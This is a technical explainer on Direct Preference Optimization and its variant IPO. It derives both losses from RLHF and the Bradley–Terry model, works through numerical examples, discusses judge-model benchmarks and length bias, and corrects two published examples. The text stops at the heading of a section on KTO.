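# The rapid proliferation of DPO variants: IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and others

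## What is DPO, and what did it replace?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human preferences. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training minimises a single loss function, which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) presented the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known through ChatGPT.

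Other researchers soon began to alter DPO's loss, and within about eighteen months dozens of new versions had appeared from Google DeepMind, start-ups and small university groups. The best known are IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) and SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization). Because so many appeared so quickly, DPO is a good case for asking how much a research group needs to contribute to language model training methods, and whether the new versions improved on the original. Both questions depend on what DPO computes, which is easiest to see from the older method it was derived from.

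### Fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability π(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. These products are tiny, so researchers work with logarithms. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is negative, and usually more negative for longer responses. The model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, is called the policy.

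Pretraining on web text makes a model fluent but not useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, whose approach became the model for later work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

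Demonstrations are laborious to write, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Comparing answers is also easier than scoring them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Comparisons therefore became the standard form of feedback. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses for each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the label depended on the contractor in more than a quarter of comparisons.

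### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from pairs, a training method needs some assumption about how preferences arise. RLHF and DPO both normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It gives each response a score r, and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

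P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, and the DPO derivation depends on this property.

The second stage of RLHF fits these scores with a neural network called the reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. If y_w is the chosen (winning) response and y_l is the rejected (losing) one, the training loss for each pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one.

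### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the third stage, the policy writes responses to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. This algorithm was usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts in this stage and no new human labels.

Left unchecked, this process goes wrong. The reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and a policy that moves outside that range can collect high scores for poor writing. RLHF therefore adds a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training:

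maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio, log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), over responses that the policy generates. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalizes drift from π_ref. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably and preserves variety. In their experiments on writing style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the reward did not measure.

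The method worked: contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But it was cumbersome. A typical PPO set-up involves the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic that estimates future reward, and the policy has to generate text throughout training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) names computational demands and unstable training as the main reasons researchers looked for alternatives.

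Online methods sample new responses from the model as it learns, while offline methods use a fixed set. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classifies PPO as online and DPO, in its basic form, as offline. Collecting new human labels during training can also help. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to summarize Reddit posts while collecting labels on its latest summaries, and another with a reward model that had learned only from labels on the original model's output. People preferred the first model 71% of the time. On simpler stylistic tasks, new labels gave no such advantage. PPO sampled new responses in both cases, so the comparison shows only the effect of the labels.

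RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. Lambert divides current post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. DPO and its variants belong to preference fine-tuning.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, reward minus a KL penalty, and in three steps reaches a loss that contains no reward model.

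The first step is to solve the objective exactly. For any reward function r, the best possible policy is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π_r, multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the best policy makes the better response about 2.7 times as probable as the other. With β = 0.1, it makes it about 22,000 times as probable. To prove that π_r is best, the objective can be rearranged into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π_r. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π_r.

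Z(x) is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible responses of exactly twenty tokens, so nobody can compute the sum directly, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation. The formula for the best policy was known well before DPO, but this constant made it hard to use.

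The second step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The reward of a response is now β times its log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

The third step inserts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and it cancels when one subtracts them. The intractable sum disappears. What remains is a probability that anyone can compute from two language models, and the DPO loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the data set:

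loss = −log σ( β · log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from RLHF with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this replacement the implicit reward, and they proved that the substitution loses no generality as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. Any reward function can take this form, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and so affects neither the preferences nor the best policy. The equivalence to RLHF depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption and on having enough data to determine the preferences. With finite data DPO can overfit, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens.

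Each gradient update on the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by β · σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen). This weight is large for pairs the model ranks wrongly and close to zero for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin. The weight proved essential. In the DPO paper, a baseline that raised one probability and lowered the other without the weight produced summaries that degenerated into repetitions of the word "when".

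The DPO loss takes about half a dozen lines of PyTorch, a deep learning library, and the paper includes the code. Training needs the policy, the frozen reference model and a file of preference pairs. The default settings were β = 0.1, a batch size of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 1e-6. When no fine-tuned model was available as the reference, the paper's experiments used a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses.

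### What the 2023 experiments found

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to six billion parameters. In the first, the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO obtained more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. In the second, GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons, while PPO won 57% at its best setting. In the third, single-turn dialogue, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the chosen responses in the data set.

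These results support the modest claim that DPO could match PPO on small models with much less work. The dialogue test had no working PPO baseline. The authors tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get it to outperform its own base model, so they used a different method as a stand-in. Whether DPO was better than PPO soon became an open question, and the 2024 study *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* reports that a carefully optimised implementation of PPO surpasses DPO.

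The DPO paper also checked GPT-4's judgments against human ones. In a direct comparison of summaries, people preferred DPO's to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions asked for conciseness and 47% when they did not, so the wording of the instructions changed which method came out ahead.

### Models as judges

That sensitivity matters because papers on DPO variants base much of their case on scores from judge models. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) describes three benchmarks as the most popular for this purpose, and in each of them a strong model grades the answers of the model under test.

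| Benchmark | Prompts | Compared with | Judge | Score | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | No other model | GPT-4 | Average rating from 1 to 10 | $10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled | $10 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts | An early GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate | $20 |

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), who built Arena-Hard, report these costs in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. At these prices, a student can afford to evaluate a new training method.

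There is fairly good evidence that judge models track human opinion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The study also found several biases. When GPT-4 compared two similar answers in both orders, it was consistent in only 65% of cases, so Arena-Hard runs every comparison in both orders.

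Length is the more serious problem for preference training, since a model can learn to write longer answers without writing better ones. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how much length could distort a score. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. Their correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. After this correction, the win rates for the same two instructions were 41.9% and 51.6%.

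The length-controlled win rate ranked models much as they were ranked on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Dubois and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94 without the length correction. Li and colleagues, using a different set of 20 leading models, got 0.92 for the same benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, and 0.93 for Arena-Hard. These correlations mostly reflect how well a benchmark orders models of quite different strength, whereas a test of DPO variants has to tell apart copies of one model trained with different losses. MT-Bench separated only 23% of model pairs with statistical confidence, against 83% for AlpacaEval 2 and 87% for Arena-Hard, so a difference of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is poor evidence that one loss is better than another.

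### One pair in numbers, and what a successor could change

A single invented pair makes the losses easier to compare. The chosen response has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 40.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 40 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −30 | −50 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −32 | −49 |
| Log-ratio | 2 | −1 |
| Implicit reward, with β = 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

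Since the reference model was frozen, training has made the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The gap between the log-ratios is 3, which becomes 0.3 when multiplied by β. The Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen response is preferred is σ(0.3), or about 57%, and the DPO loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554. When training began, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the gap was 0 and the loss was 0.693.

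Five parts of this calculation are open to change, and the main variants differ in which of them they alter.

- The logistic function converts the gap of 0.3 into a loss. It comes from the Bradley–Terry assumption, and a different curve would set a different target for the gap. IPO uses a square.
- The pairing of the data means that DPO can learn from the chosen response only alongside a rejected response to the same prompt. Many real records, such as a thumbs-up on one answer, have no partner. KTO is a method for using them.
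- The reference model supplies the −32 and the −49. It takes up memory and computation, and dropping it changes the comparison considerably: the gap in plain log-probability is 20, where the gap in log-ratios is 3. ORPO and SimPO do without it, as did SLiC-HF and RRHF, two direct losses from the spring of 2023.
- The treatment of length is easy to overlook, because DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens of a response. Averaging them gives −1.5 per token for the chosen response and −1.25 for the rejected one, so on this measure the policy still favours the rejected response. SimPO trains on the average.
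- The separate fine-tuning stage comes before DPO and normally provides both the starting point and the reference model. ORPO combines fine-tuning and preference training in a single loss.

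## What does ΨPO show about DPO, and what does IPO change?

In October 2023, five months after the DPO paper, Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined how DPO's reliance on the Bradley–Terry model affects training. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, they defined a general objective called ΨPO (Ψ-preference optimisation) and showed that RLHF and DPO are special cases of it. They argued that both can end up ignoring the KL penalty when the recorded preferences are one-sided, and they proposed IPO as a special case without this fault. They supported their argument with mathematics and small simulations but trained no language model, so the paper left open how much the fault matters in practice.

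### One objective for RLHF and DPO

ΨPO keeps RLHF's KL penalty but puts the chance of winning a comparison where the reward was. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′, both answering the same prompt. The objective is

maximise: average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts, responses y from the policy, and comparison responses y′ from a fixed model μ, which generated the responses in the data set. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and τ has the same role as β in DPO.

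RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), the log-odds of winning. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, y beats y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)). The log-odds function is the inverse of σ, so applying it gives the difference in rewards, r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over responses y′ drawn from μ then gives r(y) minus their average reward. That average doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Dropping it leaves the RLHF objective, which has the same solution as DPO.

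According to the paper's appendix, DPO and RLHF share a solution even when preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the reward-model loss has a finite minimum. A fault in DPO's objective is therefore also a fault in RLHF's, and any practical difference between them must come from how people train the models.

### Why a certain preference defeats the KL penalty

Log-odds magnify differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to its log-odds, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. An objective built on log-odds therefore rewards the second increase slightly more than the first, even though it is only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 40.

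If everyone prefers y to y′, the log-odds of that preference are infinite, and the Bradley–Terry model can express it only by an infinite difference in rewards. The best policy depends on that difference divided by τ, which is still infinite however large τ is. The policy therefore never produces y′, and the KL penalty, whose strength τ sets, stops working.

People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of them often does. In an example from Azar and colleagues, 80% of people prefer one response to another. If three people compare the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose that response. If only one person does, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%, and DPO's loss then pushes the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards toward infinity.

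Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF seemed to cope because its reward model underfits. The ideal rewards for a pair with a unanimous label are infinitely far apart, but a regularised neural network outputs moderate values. If the reward model gives a difference of 3, and the reference model finds both responses equally likely, the best policy chooses the better response 95% of the time at τ = 1 and 57% of the time at τ = 10, so a stronger penalty again keeps the policy closer to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

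One limitation of the argument is that it describes the minimum of the DPO loss, which a training run only approaches. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy, and the DPO gradient also shrinks on its own as the log-ratio gap grows. At β = 0.1, a pair whose gap has reached 50 has about 1.3% of its initial weight in the gradient. At β = 1, the weight falls that far by a gap of 5. So β still affects a model that stops training early, even where it does not affect the minimum.

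The scores go to infinity only if the responses can be split into two groups, one of which won every recorded comparison with the other. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, no such split exists, and the DPO loss is lowest when the policy equals the reference model. In language model data such a split usually does exist, because a typical response appears in only one comparison or a handful.

### Deriving the IPO loss

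Azar and colleagues blame the overfitting on the combination of an unbounded Ψ and the missing reward model. They wanted to keep DPO's simplicity, so they changed Ψ. The simplest bounded choice is Ψ(q) = q, the identity function that gives IPO its name. The objective becomes the policy's win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. Since a win rate cannot exceed 1, the KL penalty always outweighs it when τ is large enough.

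Write p(y ≻ μ) for the average chance that y beats a response from μ. By the same mathematics as in DPO, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ μ) / τ) / Z

As in DPO, the constant Z cancels when one compares two responses, which leaves one equation for every pair:

gap(y, y′) = (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)) / τ

Here the gap is the difference between the two log-ratios, which was 3 in the previous section's worked pair. A policy that satisfies all these equations is the best one. To find it, one can square the difference between the two sides of each equation, average over pairs and minimise the result.

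Every local minimum of this squared loss is a global minimum. If each response has its own adjustable score (a logit), the loss is a quadratic function of the scores. It is flat only in the direction that adds the same amount to every score, which does not change the policy. The proof requires that μ and the reference model can produce exactly the same set of responses. A later objection targeted this condition.

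The equations contain unknown win rates, while a data set gives only a label for each pair, 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. Azar and colleagues proved that the label can replace the difference in win rates, even though the two don't match on average for an individual pair. Two equally good responses have a difference of 0, but their label averages one half. The substitution works over the whole data set because the gap is a(y) − a(y′), where a is the log-ratio of a single response. Each response's log-ratio is multiplied by the labels from all its comparisons, and those labels average out to its win rate. When the two squares are expanded, the terms that involve the policy therefore have the same average, so the two losses differ only by a constant.

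This step assumes that both responses are drawn independently from the same source. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's violates this assumption, so IPO's guarantee does not cover it.

Each recorded preference can enter the loss twice, once in each order. Read as "y_w beat y_l", it asks for a gap of 1/τ. Read as "y_l lost to y_w", it asks for a gap of 0. The average of the two squares equals a single square around the midpoint, plus a constant, and this gives the loss that people use:

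loss = (gap − 1/(2τ))²

Other versions of the formula multiply it by τ or τ², which changes the scale of the loss and leaves its minimum in place. Another rearrangement, which Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, used in their code, is easier to interpret:

loss = −log(π(y_w) / π(y_l)) + τ · gap²

The first term pushes the chosen response up relative to the rejected one with constant strength. The second term pulls the gap between them back towards zero, more strongly as the gap grows. The two terms balance when the gap is 1/(2τ).

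On the worked pair with τ = 0.1, the target is 5 and the IPO loss is (3 − 5)² = 4. The next table compares the two losses at other gaps.

| Gap between log-ratios | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | IPO loss, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.371 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 2,025 |

As the gap grows, DPO's loss keeps falling, while IPO's starts to rise again once the gap passes 5. The loss for the version of SLiC that uses a reference model reaches zero at a gap of 1/τ, here 10, and stays there.

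Equal values of β and τ do not mean equal regularisation. If the data contain only two responses, compared by many people, the gap that minimises each loss depends on the share of people who prefer the better one.

| Share who prefer the better response | DPO's gap, β = 0.1 | IPO's gap, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

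When preferences are nearly even and β = τ, DPO's gap is about four times IPO's, so IPO at τ = 0.1 behaves like DPO at β = 0.4. The methods differ by more than this scale factor only when preferences are lopsided. An experiment that sets β and τ to the same value therefore mixes the effect of IPO's cap on the gap with a difference in units.

### Two and three responses, worked out

In the smallest example, there are two responses, the reference model and the source μ each give both a probability of one half, and the first response is always preferred to the second. If comparing a response with itself counts as half a win, the first response wins 3/4 of its comparisons with responses drawn from μ and the second wins 1/4. IPO divides the difference between these win rates by τ and gives the first response a probability of σ(0.5/τ), while DPO gives it a probability of 1 at any τ.

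Azar and colleagues also tried three responses in a strict order, with one recorded comparison per pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The win rates against a uniform μ are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. At τ = 1, the score gaps equal the differences in win rate, which are 1/3 between neighbours and 2/3 between a and c. IPO's loss has a target gap of 0.5 for every pair. No set of scores can meet all three targets, so the solution is a compromise.

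| | Two responses: winner | Three responses: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, τ = 10 | 0.51 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.32 |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.00 |
| DPO, any τ | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

The simulations matched this pattern. Their policy consisted of three adjustable numbers, trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always choosing *a* at every τ tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as τ rose.

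A larger simulation used 1,000 random comparisons among 1,000 equally good responses. In such a sample, roughly 230 responses win every comparison they appear in by luck, and about as many lose every one. DPO drove the probabilities of some of the unlucky responses down to around e^−57. IPO also did badly at low τ, but at higher τ it recovered a nearly uniform policy. In a related test with 100 responses, it needed far fewer comparisons than DPO to do so. These results show that IPO's τ works as intended. They are weaker evidence of which method learns better, because the correct answer was the reference policy itself, and any method that holds a policy close to its starting point would have done well.

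### Two published examples that do not add up

Two further examples in the paper need correcting before anyone repeats them.

The first example is meant to show that DPO reduces the probability of a response that never wins to 0. The printed data set has two entries, "a beat b" and "b beat a", and the paper reports that DPO ignores the reference policy here while IPO does not. But the third response, c, never appears in these data. Neither loss depends on c's score, so neither method changes it. Both losses are lowest when a and b have equal scores, so from a uniform start neither method changes the policy at all. The reported effect therefore cannot come from the printed data, and a misprint is the most likely explanation. One data set that would fit the description is "a beat b" and "c beat b", with no comparison between a and c. Then b never wins, and DPO sends its probability to 0 at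 any τ, while IPO at τ = 1 gives b 0.23 and the others 0.38 each. The general point still holds, because a response that only loses does lose all its probability under DPO.

The other example has four responses with these chances of winning:

| | against y1 | against y2 | against y3 | against y4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
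| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks y4, which beats every other response, while DPO picks y1 because y1 beats y2 99% of the time. If all pairs were sampled equally often, DPO would also pick y4. At the minimum of the DPO loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With even sampling, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so DPO must rank the responses by total wins. Solving for the scores gives about 0.83 for y4, −0.02 for y1, −0.28 for y3 and −0.54 for y2. At τ = 0.1, DPO would then choose y4 more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 78% for IPO.

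Putting the true probabilities directly into ΨPO with log-odds also favours y4, by 0.82 to 0.60, although the 99% record lifts y1 considerably. A sample with few direct comparisons between y1 and y4 could produce the published result, so the example may reflect uneven data. It is poor evidence that DPO and IPO favour different responses. In the balanced case, both favour the same response, but by different amounts.

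### What a fixed gap leaves uncontrolled

In the first substantial reply, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023) accepted the criticism of DPO but argued that IPO does not enforce the KL penalty either. Its loss controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but does not limit the probabilities themselves.

If both of the policy's log-probabilities in the worked pair fall by 10, to −40 and −60, the gap is still 3, the IPO loss is still 4 and the DPO loss is still 0.554. But the chosen response is now about 3,000 times less probable than under the reference model, and the lost probability has gone to responses that no one has compared.

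The proof that IPO has a unique solution excludes this case by assuming that the data cover everything the reference model can write. Azar and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that without full coverage there are infinitely many solutions, and full coverage is impossible with language models. Jiang and colleagues proposed a different loss that adds an explicit penalty, which they computed on the examples from supervised fine-tuning. Their objection is correct, and it narrows what can be claimed for IPO. IPO limits how far training can separate two compared responses, which is weaker than keeping the policy near the reference model.

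The cap can also leave the chosen response less probable than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) examines how often trained models rank the two correctly. IPO adds a fixed 1/(2τ) to the reference model's difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than that, the order is still wrong when the IPO loss reaches zero. If the labels on the worked pair are reversed, so that the 40-token response is the chosen one, the reference model's log-probabilities are −49 for the chosen response and −32 for the rejected one, a difference of −17. At τ = 0.1, IPO raises this to −12. The policy still finds the rejected response about 160,000 times as probable, partly because it is shorter. Only a τ below about 0.03 would reverse the order. A KL penalty is supposed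 to have this effect, since its purpose is to keep the policy close to the reference model.

Later theory separates two problems that the 2023 paper treated together: preferences that are nearly certain, and preferences that no set of scores can describe. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the second in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. Suppose that people prefer response a to b 80% of the time and b to c 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they must prefer a to c 94% of the time. If the real figure is 80%, no scores fit, even though the three responses have a consistent order. For every three responses, Wills and colleagues measure the misfit by adding the log-odds of preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. These totals are all zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. They proved that a larger model cannot remove the part of DPO's error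 that comes from this misfit.

IPO avoids this particular error by fitting the difference between two responses' win rates. A win rate is a score for a single response, so a policy can always match these differences. But because IPO uses only how each response does on average, it loses any cycle in the preferences among them.

Like Azar and colleagues, the 2026 analysis finds that the ideal DPO prediction is the log-odds, which are infinite when a preference is certain. Its main results then assume that every preference lies strictly between 0 and 1. Its guarantees for finite data also apply to models with clipped scores, meaning scores that cannot exceed a ceiling. Three years after the ΨPO paper, these guarantees for DPO still depended on assumptions that rule out the runaway gap.

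The same paper gives a reason to think that a runaway gap might do little harm. It measures how often training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other response's. Only the sign of the gap affects this measure, so a gap of 500 scores the same as a gap of 5. The paper adds that the measure does not establish that the model writes better text, since both responses in a pair may lose probability, as in the example above.

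Other theorists adopted IPO because it does not need the Bradley–Terry model. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends IPO's squared loss to training with two sets of preferences, one about quality and one about an undesirable property such as harm. The method first trains a policy for quality with the ordinary IPO loss, then trains further policies that balance quality against the undesirable property.

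### IPO on language models

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month as the IPO paper, reported overfitting in a real model. The team used DPO to train a chat model with seven billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-generated preference labels. After one pass through the data, the model overfitted strongly and ranked the training pairs perfectly. Its MT-Bench score did not suffer, which surprised the team.

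Some users nevertheless labelled the model overfitted in their evaluation tables. In Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, Nathan Lambert, one of Zephyr's authors, called this premature and pointed out that researchers often regard MT-Bench differences of this size as noise. The same caution applies to the reassuring result, because a benchmark that can distinguish few pairs of models could easily miss some damage.

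Perfect training accuracy means only that every gap is positive, so it doesn't indicate the failure that Azar and colleagues describe. A model that fitted the IPO loss exactly at τ = 0.1 would have a gap of 5 on every training pair and would also score 100%. The failure would appear as very large gaps and a collapse in the variety of the model's answers, and accuracy doesn't measure either.

Hugging Face, which maintains the TRL training library, compared DPO, IPO and KTO in January 2024. According to *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, which accompanies the code, the team trained the fine-tuned model from which Zephyr started on UltraFeedback, and a model called OpenHermes-2.5 on preferences from the OpenOrca data set. They ran each method under several settings and published the seven-billion-parameter chat models from the OpenHermes runs in a collection called *comparing dpo with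 ipo and kto*.

TRL's implementation of IPO, an option in its DPO trainer, needed a correction around this time. A tutorial in Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* series warned that "due to a discrepancy" users had to install TRL's development version. The discrepancy most likely concerned how the code handled response length. The paper's formula, like DPO's, sums log-probabilities over a response's tokens, whereas later versions of TRL averaged them for IPO.

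On the worked pair, averaging turns the log-ratios of 2 and −1 into 0.1 and −0.025 per token, so the gap falls from 3 to 0.125. At τ = 0.1 the target is still 5, and the loss rises from 4 to about 23.8. A gap of 5 per token would be enormous, so the averaged version regularises much more weakly at the same τ. It also no longer solves the objective from which Azar and colleagues derived the loss. Results labelled "IPO" can therefore come from two different methods, depending on the code.

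The paper includes no language model experiment, so it gave practitioners no settings for training one. In August 2026 TRL still offered IPO, and the *Paper Index* in Hugging Face's documentation, which lists settings for reproducing papers, gave a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 90. Those numbers come from the simulation with 1,000 equally good responses. The learning rate is 10,000 times the one the same page gives for DPO, and using it to fine-tune a whole language model would probably ruin the model.

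### Online IPO and Nash equilibria

IPO maximises the win rate against μ, the source of the data, so the responses it favours depend on what μ tends to produce. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the data contain 80% rock, 10% paper and 10% scissors. Counting a tie as half a win, paper wins 85% of the time, rock 50% and scissors 15%. IPO therefore shifts the policy towards paper, even though always playing paper loses every game against scissors.

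Calandriello and colleagues, who included six of IPO's seven inventors, removed this dependence. Their online IPO uses the same loss, but both responses come from the policy as it currently stands, and a trained preference model labels them. The opponent now improves along with the policy, and training can settle only where

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π) / τ)

This equation has the policy on both sides and is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, each player chooses a policy and receives its win rate against the other's policy, minus its own KL penalty and plus the opponent's KL penalty. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium is to play all three moves equally often.

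Online IPO's average update also provably points in the same direction as the update in self-play, where a policy improves by playing against a copy of itself. Online DPO lacks this property. When there are only two possible responses, it has the same solution as the self-play game only if people are evenly split between them.

The result connected IPO to Nash-MD, a method Munos and colleagues published in December 2023 to find such equilibria by reinforcement learning. Online IPO is exactly equivalent only to the self-play version of Nash-MD, though Winata and colleagues describe online IPO and Nash-MD as equivalent. Ordinary Nash-MD uses a blend of the current policy and the reference model as the opponent. Calandriello and colleagues used the same blend in another variant, IPO-MD. Blending has an effect similar to increasing τ. If the reference model has a weight of 0.25 in the blend,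 the blended policy is the equilibrium of a game in which τ is a third larger.

The experiments with the online methods used news summarisation, with a 770-million-parameter policy and a three-billion-parameter preference model. Google's PaLM 2 model judged the summaries. Online IPO beat online DPO in 61% of comparisons and ordinary reinforcement learning in 79%, and was indistinguishable from IPO-MD. The comparison with DPO is fairer, because both methods had the same choice of settings and training lengths. The reinforcement learning version was fixed at 10,000 steps, while every other method was represented by whichever version, from up to 30,000 steps, did best against it.

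The paper also varied τ. IPO and DPO behaved alike at small values, but IPO's score fell much faster at large ones. The paper correctly attributes this to IPO's stronger regularisation, though the fourfold difference in units would produce some of the same pattern.

However, the experiment did not test the overfitting argument. The preference model supplied a probability for each pair, such as 80%, and the training loss weighted the two possible outcomes accordingly. With such labels, the DPO loss for a pair reaches its minimum at a finite gap, so IPO's advantage on this task must have had another cause.

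## How does KTO learn from single ratings instead of pairs?

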